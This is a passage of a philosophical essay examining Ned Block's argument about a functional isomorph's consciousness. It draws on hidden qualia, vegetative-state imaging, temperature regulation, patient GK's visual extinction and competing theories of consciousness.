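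In one argument, he compares introspection with eyesight. We can't see ultraviolet light or tiny things far away, because our ancestors got by without seeing them. Forming accurate beliefs about one's own brain states also takes special equipment, and our ancestors probably had little use for knowing about every experience. So we should expect introspection to miss some experiences.

Shiller also lists five ways hidden qualia might occur: in regions remote from the cortex, as duplicates in the two hemispheres, as a kind of static from neurons that fire at random, in the deepest sleep, or as a background that never changes and so is never worth noticing. If we give each a probability of 10 per cent (an invented figure) and treat them as independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

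The answer depends heavily on whether the five are independent. If experience requires access, none of them exists, so a person's doubts about all five may have the same source. If either all five exist or none does, the answer is 10 per cent again.

Shiller concludes that we aren't justified in believing that we have no hidden qualia. He doesn't claim to have established that we have them. He borrows an example from Ernest Sosa, in which someone looks at a field of grey dots. Even if the field contains no dot of a certain shade, she isn't justified in believing so until she has looked the field over. We can't look over the cerebellum in a similar way by introspection.

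This conclusion depends on the assumption that the qualities of mental states are intrinsically conscious, which Rosenthal (2023) denies in *Qualities and Consciousness*. On his view, a quality we were in no way aware of would be unconscious, so there would be no hidden experience.

The cells that control the pituitary are in the hypothalamus, a small region above it. For people who keep Shiller's assumptions, the lack of reports of experience from these cells is weak evidence that they produce none, because we might expect no reports either way. However, the positive case for experience there is weak too. Shiller's main example is the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which has an enormous number of highly organised neurons and uses sensory information to guide movement. He considers the case for experience in the cerebellum about as strong as the case for experience in relatively simple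 vertebrates. The groups of cells that trigger the pituitary to release a hormone are far smaller and do far less.

### Studying consciousness as a natural kind

Nicholas Shea (2012) thinks that scientists can find evidence of consciousness beyond reports without first knowing whether experience includes access. In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, he suggests treating consciousness as a natural kind, a natural property that supports a wide range of inferences from one case to another. For example, biologists first identified genes by patterns in how traits are inherited. Once they knew that DNA produced those patterns, they could also identify genes that don't follow them.

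Shea begins with ordinary signs that a person has consciously perceived something, such as saying so, pressing a button to pick it out, using it in planning what to do, or remembering it later. He treats these signs as fallible, and the next step is to look for as many other differences as possible between cases with and without them. In one kind of experiment, people hear a tone and feel a puff of air in the eye. If the puff comes while the tone is still sounding, they learn to blink at the tone whether or not they can report the connection. If the puff comes shortly after the tone has stopped, they seem to learn only when they can report it. Learning to blink at the tone despite this gap might therefore be a further test for consciousness.

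With enough tests, scientists can check which results occur together. If they all form a single cluster with one underlying cause, that is good evidence that experience and access always occur together. If they form two clusters, one might reflect access, the wide availability of information, and the other might reflect, for example, activity that reverberates locally in the cortex. A person with the local activity but no access would then be a candidate for experience without access.

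Shea uses an imaginary population to argue that a test developed from people's reports could still overrule a report. In this population, only 8 per cent of the cases without access are conscious, but 91 per cent of those that pass the new test are. Someone could therefore treat lack of access as a sign of unconsciousness in general, but disregard it whenever the new test came out positive.

Shea also considers the objection that the local activity might only be a precursor of experience. He answers that our concept of experience refers to whatever makes our everyday inferences about experience succeed, and that some of those inferences would depend on the local activity. Readers who worry about hidden qualia may feel that this point about reference leaves open whether anything is felt. Shea admits that the matter looks different to someone who picks out experience only from her own case,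 and he proposes further research on how people apply such concepts to themselves. At the time of writing, he thought a single cluster was more likely.

If the programme succeeded, it would identify the difference in kind between conscious and unconscious human processes that Block only supposes in P2. Physiologists could then check whether the cells that control the pituitary had the property that marks conscious processes. If the cells lacked it, that would be better evidence that their activity is unconscious than the absence of a report. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because all the starting cases come from people who perceive, decide and remember. If experience came in more than one natural kind, the method could miss a kind that had no outward signs.

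### Processes that continue in unresponsive patients

Block's phrase "irreversible vegetative coma" combines two different conditions. Patients in a coma lie with their eyes closed and do not wake, while patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have cycles of sleeping and waking, but show no sign of awareness. The standard American definition of the vegetative state, from a task force of medical societies in 1994, requires that the hypothalamus and brainstem still control the body's automatic functions, at least partly. Doctors use facts such as temperature regulation to identify these patients, so it is not a discovery that the patients regulate their temperature. The claim that they experience nothing does need evidence, and doctors have mostly judged this from behaviour.

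In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a young woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state after a traffic accident. They put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her house. As Block recounts, the tennis request activated her premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, and the house request activated an area that responds to places. Her responses were indistinguishable from those of healthy people. Paul Matthews objected that the word "tennis" might have set off an automatic association. Owen replied that the activity had lasted 30 seconds, until he asked her to stop.

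Naccache was also sceptical. In comments quoted by The Psychologist, he asked why the woman never made a deliberate movement if she was conscious and her motor pathways were undamaged. He also warned against generalising from her to most vegetative patients, who typically have much more extensive brain damage. Scientific American's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate* reported that Owen and his collaborators later tested 54 patients, five of whom responded. Doctors had classified four of the five as vegetative, but on re-examination found signs of minimal consciousness in two of those four. One patient answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and his house for the other. Naccache called this "clear-cut evidence of consciousness".

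The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), combined data on 353 adults with disorders of consciousness, gathered at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Trained staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within a week, researchers also asked the patient to do something such as imagine playing tennis, and looked for a response with functional MRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded on functional MRI, EEG or both.

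Some of the 241 patients showed signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes, so it is inaccurate to describe this result as one in four vegetative patients, as people often do. Of the 140 patients classed as comatose or vegetative by bedside examination, 28 (one in five) responded. That rate may not hold elsewhere, because the patients were not a random sample and the rate of covert responses at individual centres ranged from 2 to 45 per cent.

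The same study included 112 patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside. The tests detected a response in only 43 of them and missed the other 62 per cent. A patient who shows no response on the tests may therefore still be conscious.

Tests for covert command-following can also give false positives. According to *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, one widely cited result depended on treating trials within the same block as independent, which can make chance patterns look like responses. Even if some positive results are wrong, a vegetative diagnosis is still poor evidence that a patient experiences nothing. Levy and Savulescu (2009), in *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness*, found the imaging evidence strongly suggestive of consciousness in some patients, while allowing that it had other interpretations.

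None of this suggests that temperature regulation is felt. A woman who imagines playing tennis uses her cortex to do it, and the scan gives no reason to think that she feels her hypothalamus adjusting her hormones. Her case only means that Block should have chosen patients who more certainly lack experience. Patients who meet the clinical tests for brain death would be a better choice, and his pituitary example applies to many of them. Michael Nair-Collins and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2016 and found that in roughly half of such patients, the hypothalamus and pituitary still release the hormone that stops the kidneys from losing too much water.

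If a process continues in a patient who certainly experiences nothing, then it isn't enough for experience on its own, but it may still contribute to experience in other people. Block's 2007 paper discusses the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, which becomes more active when people experience seeing a face. It is a candidate for what Block calls the core neural basis of that experience, the part of the brain state that distinguishes it from other experiences. The total neural basis also includes whatever else must be present for there to be any experience. Block says that he has never heard anyone claim that a fusiform face area kept alive in a bottle would have experiences. If the area went on responding to faces in a patient who experienced nothing, we wouldn't conclude that it underlies only unconscious states in healthy people, because in them it helps to make up the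 experience of seeing a face. Likewise, hormone control in a brain-dead patient doesn't show that hormone control contributes nothing to experience in the rest of us.

### Feeling cold and keeping warm

Temperature regulation, the first item on Block's list, consists of several processes, and people notice some of them much more than others. When the skin cools, signals travel through the spinal cord to the brain by at least two routes. One route passes through the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, to the insula, a fold of cortex that is active when people feel cold. The other passes through the parabrachial nucleus in the upper brainstem to the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. The preoptic area also senses the brain's own temperature, and it acts on the body through the lower brainstem and spinal cord. In the cold, sympathetic nerves narrow the blood vessels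 in the skin and motor nerves make the muscles shiver. Sympathetic nerves also switch on the sweat glands in the heat.

Kazuhiro Nakamura and Shaun Morrison traced the preoptic route in rats in 2008 and described it as parallel to the route for perceiving temperature. When people shiver, they feel cold skin and shaking muscles, but they could feel both without feeling any of the preoptic area's work. Under general anaesthesia, the blood vessels in patients' skin still narrow if the patients get cold enough, although they have to cool by a few degrees more than someone who is awake.

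Chosen behaviour, such as putting on a coat, may not depend on the thalamic route for felt temperature. Takaki Yahiro and colleagues reported in 2017 that rats with damage to this route still moved away from floors that were too hot or too cold, but rats with damage to the parabrachial nucleus did not. So the parabrachial nucleus serves both the automatic responses and the rats' choices. Because rats can't report what they feel, we don't know whether those with thalamic damage chose without feeling the temperature or felt it without the thalamic route.

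The preoptic area itself seems easier to separate from choice. In 1970, Evelyn Satinoff and Joel Rutstein found that rats with damage there could no longer keep warm automatically, but would still press a lever to turn on a heat lamp. So "temperature regulation" is too broad a name for a process that underlies only unconscious states. The commands the preoptic area sends to the sweat glands and blood vessels are a better candidate.

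The pituitary example needs similar care because Block doesn't say which stage of regulation he has in mind. When the blood becomes too concentrated, sensors near the hypothalamus make the pituitary release a hormone that conserves water, and they also make us thirsty. A state of those sensors therefore helps produce a feeling as well as regulate the pituitary. If the isomorph's pain analogue were a state of that kind, we would have much less reason for doubt than if it were a state of the cells that release the hormone.

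### Solms on feeling and homeostasis

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms would go much further. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), he argues that feeling originates in homeostasis, the process that keeps things such as a body's temperature, water and blood gases within the limits it needs to survive. He thinks a creature registers movement away from those limits as an unpleasant feeling and movement back towards them as a pleasant one. He locates the source of feeling in the upper brainstem and thinks the cortex mainly supplies its content.

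Solms agrees that the body can deal with many needs automatically, usually without our noticing them. We rarely feel the need for oxygen while breathing normally, but it becomes overwhelming if the airway is blocked. According to Solms, a creature feels a need when that need has to compete with others and the creature must work out what to do in circumstances that its reflexes don't cover.

This would change how we should interpret Block's isomorph. A state that regulates the pituitary in people works automatically, so on Solms's view it could be unfelt. In the isomorph, a state of the same regulatory kind registers injury, competes with other needs and drives decisions, which is close to how Solms describes a feeling. The discovery would then be evidence for consciousness, and the ratio in the earlier numerical example would be above 1, when Block needs it to be below 1.

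The best evidence for Solms's view is that small injuries to the upper brainstem can abolish consciousness. In 2016 David Fischer and colleagues compared brainstem injuries that had caused comas with others that hadn't, and found that damage to one small region in the upper pons, close to the parabrachial nucleus, was strongly associated with coma. Solms also points to children born without most of their cortex, who seem to have feelings.

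Critics reply that the brainstem may be necessary for consciousness without producing it, just as a television needs a power supply that doesn't produce the picture. Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown argued in 2017 that circuits below the cortex control the body's responses to threats but don't produce fear, which arises only when networks in the cortex represent what is going on. If they are right, homeostatic states can strongly influence what we feel without being feelings.

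Block is closer to Solms than his 2002 list suggests. He distinguishes things that merely cause or sustain consciousness, such as blood flow to the brain, from things that are part of what it is to be conscious, and he finds it much more plausible that activation of the upper brainstem is part of it. In his terms, the brainstem would belong to the total neural basis of every experience, but not to the core neural basis of any particular one. But the coma evidence concerns only the brainstem's role in keeping the cortex awake. Controlling the sweat glands is a different function, even if neighbouring cells perform it, so the evidence gives little support to the idea that regulation itself is felt. Solms's theory is a reason to be less confident in P3 for homeostatic processes, but it is too contested to justify giving P3 up.

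### People born without a cerebellum

The cerebellum avoids most of these complications. It mainly coordinates movement and has no special role in keeping the body's internal conditions stable, so Solms's theory gives no particular reason to expect feeling there. Shiller says it contains about half of the brain's neurons, but a count published in 2009 by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues puts its share at about four-fifths.

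A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum. Feng Yu and colleagues described a woman in China who learned at 24 that she had none, after going to hospital with dizziness and nausea. She had been late to speak and walk, and had never walked steadily. But she could describe her symptoms to her doctors, and nobody has suggested that she had no experiences.

This supports P2, Block's supposed difference in kind, in a way that the hypothalamus can't. If many neurons in an elaborate arrangement were enough for consciousness, we would expect losing the cerebellum to greatly affect a person's experience. It doesn't seem to, and a difference in kind would explain why. For example, excitation in the cerebral cortex travels in loops, whereas the cerebellar cortex has few such loops.

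Even so, the woman's case shows only that people can have experiences without a cerebellum. The cerebellum may still contribute to experience in people who have one. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, and nobody concludes from the patients' remaining conscious that the lost hemisphere underlay only unconscious states. Similarly, a person who loses her visual cortex still hears music and feels pain, although that cortex used to underlie what she saw. Someone born without a structure may also have developed other ways of performing its functions.

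People who lose part of the cerebellum as adults, after a stroke for example, can compare their lives before and after. They complain of clumsiness and slurred speech, and some have trouble planning or controlling their emotions, but they don't typically say that a whole type of experience has disappeared. This is good evidence that the cerebellum is not the basis of any familiar type of experience. Shiller could answer that nobody would notice the loss of a hidden experience. That reply is consistent, but it applies to any structure, so it gives us no special reason to suspect the cerebellum.

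### How much the example needs

Block's argument doesn't depend on the example of temperature regulation, or even the pituitary, because he only supposes P2 and P3, and any suitable process, real or imagined, would work. If the state that regulates the pituitary turned out to be felt, he could use the final commands to the sweat glands or tissue from the cerebellum instead. If every process in the human brain contributed to some experience, he could still ask us to imagine people with brains unlike ours in that respect.

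He doesn't need certainty that the process is unconscious either. In the earlier example with invented numbers, discovering the overlap lowered the probability that the isomorph was conscious from 0.67 to 0.20. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that people feel the pituitary-regulating state, and that if they do, the overlap should leave the isomorph's probability at 0.67. Assuming that finding the state in the isomorph doesn't change her view of what it does in people, her new probability should be 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.20, or about 0.32, so the discovery still removes much of the support. But if she thought there was a 75% chance that people feel the state, her probability would fall only to about 0.55.

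## Whether a mechanism that is unconscious in us could be conscious elsewhere

Even if no human has ever felt the state that regulates the pituitary, the isomorph might feel it. Block allows for this when he says that discovering the state is unconscious in us would not prove the isomorph unconscious, "since the contexts of the neural realizers are different". In people, the state makes a gland release hormones, whereas in the isomorph it causes moaning, avoidance and the belief that one is in pain. If such a change of context can make an unfelt process felt, P4 is doubtful, because what we know about the state in people would be weak evidence about whether the isomorph feels it.

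### Core and total

Philosophers usually discuss this using Sydney Shoemaker's 1981 distinction between core and total realizers. Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, explains it with the stock example of pain being realized by the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. C-fibre stimulation can't play pain's role alone, because it leads to wincing and complaint only when other parts of the nervous system are active too. Shoemaker calls it a core realizer, the state of the part that most obviously has a crucial causal role. A total realizer is a state of the whole system that contains the core realizer and is sufficient for the property, in this case pain.

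Blood pressure works the same way. If someone's pressure is 120/80, we might pick out the condition of her heart and arteries as the core realizer. But the same heart and arteries could give a different reading in a different circulatory system. Wilson adds that what we pick out as the core depends partly on the questions we ask and what we already know.

Block's core and total neural basis are modelled on the distinction between core and total realizers, but they concern experience instead of function. The isomorph has, by stipulation, a total realizer of pain's role, which guarantees that something plays that role. It is an open question whether the isomorph also has a total neural basis of pain, which would guarantee that something hurts. Only someone who thinks that the role is enough for pain can treat a total realizer and a total neural basis as the same thing.

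In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2000) similarly distinguishes the brain systems that correlate with a general state, such as being awake or dreaming, from those that correlate with particular contents, such as seeing a horizontal line. Block thinks there may be a single neural background to all experience, made up of connections between the cortex and the upper brainstem, including the thalamus. He thinks perhaps the best evidence is that different general anaesthetics all seem to disable connections to the thalamus.

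### The pituitary state in its new surroundings

The isomorph can't share everything with an unconscious human process. If its total brain state when injured were of a kind that occurs in people without any experience, a physicalist would have to conclude that it felt nothing, since the same total state can't be sufficient for experience in one being and not in another. The discovery would then prove that the isomorph felt nothing, and Block denies that it proves this. So the isomorph and people must share something less than the total state, such as the core realizer of the pain role, or the individual parts of the brain but not their arrangement.

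That means the pituitary state could be one ingredient of a feeling that people never have because they lack the other ingredients. But the missing ingredient can't simply be Block's neural background, because a woman who is awake and reading has that background while her hypothalamus regulates her pituitary, and she doesn't feel the regulation. Either the pituitary state is the wrong sort of thing to be the core of an experience, or it has to be connected to the background in a way that it isn't in people.

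The isomorph's version has many connections that ours lacks. We can't test in a person what those connections would do to the state, but we can look for other human brain activity that stays roughly the same while its surroundings change, and check whether the experience changes.

### A face that the patient denies seeing

A man known as GK had a stroke that damaged a small part of his right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, and left his visual cortex intact. He could see a single object on either side, but when objects appeared on both sides at once, he usually reported only the one on the right. Neurologists call this visual extinction, and they commonly explain it as a bias of attention away from the left.

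Geraint Rees and colleagues described their first scanning study of GK in *Unconscious activation of visual cortex in the damaged right hemisphere* (2000). They briefly showed him black-and-white pictures of faces or houses on the left, the right or both sides, and he pressed a button to report where he had seen something. The important comparison was between trials in which he saw only the right one of two pictures and trials with only a right-hand picture. His report was the same in both, so any extra activity in the right hemisphere, which receives signals from the left side of space, came from the picture he had missed.

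They found such activity in the primary visual cortex and the areas just beyond it. Its location and time course were similar to those of the response to a single, clearly seen picture on the left. They also compared missed faces with missed houses and found some response specific to faces near the fusiform face area, "but only at low statistical threshold".

A second study, *Neural correlates of conscious and unconscious vision in parietal extinction* (Rees, Wojciulik and colleagues), found a robust response to missed faces in the right fusiform face area. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Evoked Potential Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Vision* (Driver, Vuilleumier and colleagues, 2001) describes two changes from the first study. Pictures appeared every 3 seconds instead of every 9, which gave more statistical power. GK had also partly recovered and now missed the left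 picture on only 28 per cent of two-picture trials, so the researchers could compare missed pictures with seen ones under the same conditions. Activity was higher when he saw the left picture than when he missed it, both in the visual cortex of the damaged hemisphere and in parietal and frontal areas of the undamaged one.

Block writes that GK's face area "lights up almost as much" when he denies seeing a face as when he reports one. This summary is generous, because the first study's result was weak and, in the second study, the visual cortex on that side was more active when GK saw the picture. *Have I Been Touched?*, a review of touch, describes the same pattern across many scanning studies of extinction, in which the visual cortex responds to missed pictures but less than to single pictures that patients see.

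Electrical recordings suggest that the difference starts early. Martin Eimer and colleagues showed GK the same pictures while recording from electrodes on his scalp. When he reported both pictures, they found two early visual responses over his damaged hemisphere, weaker than those on the other side. These responses seemed to be absent when he missed the left picture. Driver and colleagues suggested that the parietal damage may disrupt feedback to the visual areas, but they wanted the findings confirmed in more patients.

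### Three readings of GK

Block offers three explanations of GK's case. The face area might not be the whole core neural basis of seeing a face, or it might be the whole core while some other part of the total basis is missing. Or GK might have an experience of the face that he can't know about. All three predict that he will deny seeing a face, so his denial doesn't help us choose between them.

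Other studies somewhat favour the first explanation. *The fusiform face area is not sufficient for face recognition* (Steeves, Culham and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient who could not recognise faces although she had a working fusiform face area. She lacked another face-responsive area nearby. Recognising a face isn't the same as experiencing one, but her case makes it less likely that a single patch of cortex is enough to produce the experience.

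The missing element could also be a connection. Patrik Vuilleumier and colleagues scanned another patient, CW, who missed left-hand faces on 68 per cent of two-picture trials. When CW saw the left face, activity in the fusiform area was more closely coupled with activity in left parietal and frontal areas. *Neural correlates of consciousness* (Rees, 2014) describes a similar result in healthy people. A simple shape appeared, quickly followed by a second that made it hard to see. Activity in the early visual areas that the first shape stimulated did not track its visibility, but those areas became less coupled with higher visual areas as the first shape became less visible.

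Block defines the core as whatever distinguishes one experience from another, so this coupling is part of the core if it helps to make an experience one of a face rather than a house, and part of the rest of the total basis if it is needed for seeing anything at all. The scans don't show which is true. The choice matters little for the pituitary example, because either way the same kind of activity occurs with an experience on some trials and without it on others, depending on what the rest of the brain is doing.

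The third reading is harder to assess, and Block leaves the case undecided. In a passage that Pautz and Stoljar reproduce, he asks what would make such an experience *GK's*. Someone who thinks that experience doesn't depend on access could answer that it is his because it occurs in the same brain, against the same neural background, as his experience of the picture on the right. This reading also has mixed consequences for Block's pituitary example. If local activity is enough for GK to experience a face, then what happens inside a process matters a great deal, which helps P4. But then people can have experiences that they sincerely deny, so it is harder to establish that pituitary regulation is unfelt, as P3 requires.

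Another study has the same ambiguity. Rees reports that a sound played 200 milliseconds after a picture disappeared helped people to report what had been at a particular place, and increased the associated activity in early visual cortex. A sound played after one second didn't help. Rees takes this to mean that the sound made an otherwise unseen picture visible. Block could say that people had already seen the picture and the sound only gave them access to it, as he says about the rectangles.

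If the first or second reading is right, GK is a real case of what Block's parenthesis describes. If scientists had recorded from GK's right face area only on trials when he missed the face, they would have classed its activity as unconscious, like the control of blood sugar, and they would have been wrong to conclude that the same activity in someone else was unfelt. Our evidence about the pituitary state is similarly limited, because we have observed that state in only one role.

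However, the comparison is limited. GK's face area was a good candidate for consciousness before anyone scanned him, because in other people its activity rises and falls with the experience of faces. We have no such evidence for the pituitary state. GK's case makes it more believable that surroundings can affect whether the right sort of activity is conscious, but it gives us no reason to think the pituitary state is the right sort.

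### Looking for differences instead of places

In *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, Klein, Hohwy and Bayne think that the whole search for neural correlates rests on a doubtful assumption, which they call the Lite-Brite model. A Lite-Brite is a toy where you push coloured pegs into a lit board to make a picture, and each peg adds its own dot regardless of the others. If consciousness were like that, each element of an experience would have its own correlate in the brain, and we could find the correlates one by one. They say it is very much an open question whether this model is plausible.

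They suggest that scientists look for "difference makers" instead, based on the idea that we can change an effect by intervening on its cause. If we silenced the cells that make GK's pituitary release a hormone, his hormone levels would change, but presumably his experience wouldn't change straight away. We could then say that those cells make no direct difference to experience *in GK*, but we couldn't infer the same about a brain where they were connected to everything else.

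This is a problem for P4 if it assumes that a type of state that is unconscious in one brain must be unconscious in any other. But the proposal doesn't give us a way to test the isomorph. Silencing its pituitary state would certainly stop the moaning, but we would need to know whether it also stopped a feeling. If the isomorph said that it did, that would be more of the functional evidence whose force is in question.

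### What counts as the same mechanism

The argument requires a more precise definition of "the same state." If the definition is so broad that any firing neurons count, finding the same state in the isomorph gives us no reason for doubt. All human brain processes involve firing neurons, including the ones that underlie pain. A very narrow definition could require the same cells with the same connections to the rest of the brain. The isomorph would then share no mechanism with us and P3 would be false, because the pituitary state in people isn't connected to speech or the limbs.

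P4 therefore needs a kind broad enough that one instance can regulate a gland and another can play the role of pain, but narrow enough to exclude every human process that underlies an experience. Block notices a related difficulty in deciding whether a functional property has several realizers. Two people can agree that two neural properties differ and still disagree about whether they are variants of one property or substantially different. He doesn't apply this to the pituitary example, but someone who doubts P3 could.

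Even a kind that meets both conditions might be useless. Suppose all the unconscious processes on Block's list took place within four centimetres of the centre of the head and all the conscious ones further out. Depth would then sort human processes perfectly, but finding the isomorph's pain analogue deep in its head would give us no reason to doubt that the analogue was conscious. We also need some reason to think the kind has to do with why the processes are conscious or unconscious.

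In the cortex, cell type doesn't separate conscious from unconscious processing. Chalmers describes experiments by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues in which each of a monkey's eyes sees a different picture, such as horizontal lines in one and vertical lines in the other. People in this situation see first one picture and then the other, and trained monkeys press bars to indicate which one they see. In the primary visual cortex, many cells that respond to vertical lines keep firing when the monkey indicates horizontal. In the inferior temporal cortex, several stages further on, nearly all the active cells match what the monkey indicates. Both regions contain the same broad types of cortical neuron, so if the monkey's experience goes with the second region and not the first, cell type doesn't explain why.

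A better candidate is a pattern of local wiring, such as the loops that are common in the cerebral cortex and rare in the cerebellar cortex. We can describe this difference without mentioning what either structure is connected to, so a sheet of loop-free tissue could in principle take on a new role and still count as the same kind. Some theories of consciousness also give loops an important role, which is a reason to think the difference is relevant. Block's example would have been stronger if the isomorph's pain ran on tissue like the cerebellum's. With the pituitary, he would first have to say what the regulating state has in common with other unconscious processes besides being unfelt.

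### One circuit, several jobs

The choice of a kind also depends on how easily a neural circuit can change function. Some circuits do so within seconds. In crabs, a network of about thirty neurons controls the muscles of the stomach. Eve Marder and other researchers found that chemicals released in this network can switch a neuron from the rhythm that filters food to the slower one that chews it, while the cells and their connections remain in place.

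In 2012, Sophie Knobloch and colleagues reported that in rats, some hypothalamic neurons that send the hormone oxytocin to the pituitary also have branches that reach the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. When the researchers made these branches release oxytocin there, frightened rats froze less. So it's at least plausible that a cell of this type could affect behaviour as well as a gland. But freezing less is far from the whole role of pain, and the study doesn't show whether the rats felt anything different.

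The fusiform face area can also respond to unusual input. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* describes a device that turns pictures from a head-mounted camera into sounds. When people who had been blind from an early age used it to explore simple drawings, drawings of faces activated the left fusiform face area. The area presumably contributes something different to their experience than to that of a sighted person looking at a face.

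These cases make it riskier to claim that a kind of circuit underlies *only* unconscious states, since it may have functions that nobody has found. They also make Block's imagined rewiring easier to accept. But none of them shows an unfelt process becoming a felt one when it takes on a new function. To show that, we would need a theory of what makes a process felt rather than unfelt.

### What four theories imply

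The best-known scientific theories of consciousness differ on whether the isomorph's surroundings would help make it conscious. According to global workspace theory, information is conscious if it is widely available within the system. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires signals to travel back from later stages of sensory processing to earlier ones, because he thinks the first sweep forward through the brain is unconscious. According to higher-order theories, such as David Rosenthal's, a state is conscious when its owner represents herself as being in it.

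Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory assigns each system an amount of integrated information, written Φ, based on how much the system's parts constrain one another's past and future states. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) sets out the theory's rule for which systems are conscious. They are the "core complexes", subsystems whose Φ is greater than that of any other subsystem with which they share a part. For example, a person's brain exchanges a great deal of information with the rest of her body, but some region of the brain has a higher Φ by itself than together with the body, so only that region is the subject of her experience.

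| Theory | Is the isomorph's analogue of pain conscious? | How much should the overlap worry us? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Probably, because the isomorph can use it in speech, memory and planning | Little, unless the workspace has to be built as it is in humans |
| Recurrent processing | Unclear, because common-sense psychology doesn't mention feedback between stages | A lot, if states of this kind lack the feedback in us and still lack it in the isomorph |
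| Higher-order | Probably, because the isomorph believes that it is in pain | Little, because the belief need not be conscious itself |
| Integrated information | Unclear, because Φ depends on physical causes and effects inside the brain, not on pain's everyday role | It depends on whether the new connections bring the state into the system with the highest Φ |

On Rosenthal's theory, the thought that makes a state conscious is usually unconscious, so it would be unsurprising if such a thought ran on an unconscious kind of mechanism. Block's supposition that all the isomorph's brain states are of unconscious kinds, including the one that realizes its belief about being in pain, therefore doesn't show that the higher-order entry is too generous. A critic can still ask whether the belief represents pain at all if there is no pain for it to be about.

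According to integrated information theory, the same cells can be inside the conscious system in one brain and outside it in another, because whether they belong to it depends on the Φ of every system they overlap with. An earlier proposal by Gerald Edelman and Tononi allowed for the same kind of change within a single brain. *A theory of consciousness* (2018) describes this proposal as one in which a loop between the thalamus and the cortex forms a "dynamic core" of groups of neurons that vary over time. Integrated information theory also gives another reason to doubt P3. A group of cells outside the main conscious system could have the highest Φ among the systems it overlaps with, and it would then have a small experience of its own.

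The oldest dispute here is whether wide availability is enough for experience. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) compares four neural theories, including the global workspace, and traces access consciousness to a global working memory but phenomenal consciousness to either recurrent processing or complex representations. If that is correct, the isomorph's ability to reason about its injury shows that it has access consciousness, but we would have to look inside its brain to find out whether it also has phenomenal consciousness.

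### A test of two of the theories

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions beforehand. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and measured their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

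Both theories did badly on some predictions. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the researchers didn't find this. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared. The second burst was mostly missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features that people could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned. But integrated information theory correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last about as long as the picture did, and global workspace theory correctly predicted that frontal areas would briefly synchronise with visual ones.

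Researchers still dispute the verdict on synchronisation. In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) is more concerned with what any verdict would have meant. The consortium distinguished each theory's mathematical or computational core from its proposals about where and how the human brain implements it, and tested only the proposals. Supporters can therefore blame a failure on the implementation but claim a success for the whole theory. To prevent this, Chis-Ciure proposes that a success should support a claim only if the matching failure would have counted against that claim.

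By that rule, the test has almost no bearing on the isomorph. The entries in the table come from the theories' cores, such as the claim that wide availability makes a content conscious in any brain. Under the terms the consortium agreed on, no result about the human prefrontal cortex could have counted against that claim, so a better result couldn't have supported it either. The design is also limited for our purposes because it compared conscious states with one another and didn't address why some processes, like the regulation of the pituitary, are not conscious at all. As Chis-Ciure notes, the researchers assumed that people consciously saw every picture, and they checked this in a separate experiment. Similar tests of other theories are in progress.

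### If the mechanism matters, and if the surroundings do

The defeater is strongest if a process's internal workings, such as the presence or absence of local loops, determine whether it is felt, because moaning won't supply whatever the pituitary state lacks in people. On the invented figures from earlier, a ratio of 1/8 would then be reasonable, and the probability that the isomorph is conscious would fall from 0.67 to 0.20.

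The defeater can survive even if the pituitary state is unconscious in us because of its surroundings. Surroundings can matter in two ways. First, an experience may need some particular process to accompany it, such as a certain kind of exchange between the thalamus and the cortex. Such a process belongs to the basis of every human experience, so it isn't of a kind that underlies only unconscious states. Block supposes that *all* of the isomorph's states are of such kinds, so the isomorph lacks the process. The defeater is then about as strong as it would be if the pituitary state were unconscious because of its own nature.

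The other possibility is that consciousness depends on how states are connected and what they do for one another. The isomorph's pituitary state differs from ours in just this respect. If its new connections are the ones that experience requires, the overlap is no reason for doubt, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.67. Block's parenthesis gives real help to the case that the isomorph is conscious only under this possibility. Block should find this possibility the least likely, because he expects consciousness to depend on biology.

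GK's scans and the masking experiments suggest that connections between areas matter to whether people see something. They don't show whether the connections matter because of what they do or because of the kind of activity they produce in human cortex. Someone who puts 40 per cent of her confidence in local mechanism, 20 per cent in an accompanying process and 40 per cent in connections should end up at 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.67, or about 0.39, if finding the overlap doesn't change this division.

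## What functional similarity is evidence of

How much the overlap should lower our confidence that the isomorph is conscious also depends on why its similarity to us raised that confidence. Block takes it as obvious that the similarity is a reason to think the isomorph is conscious (P1), but doesn't say at that point what kind of reason it is.

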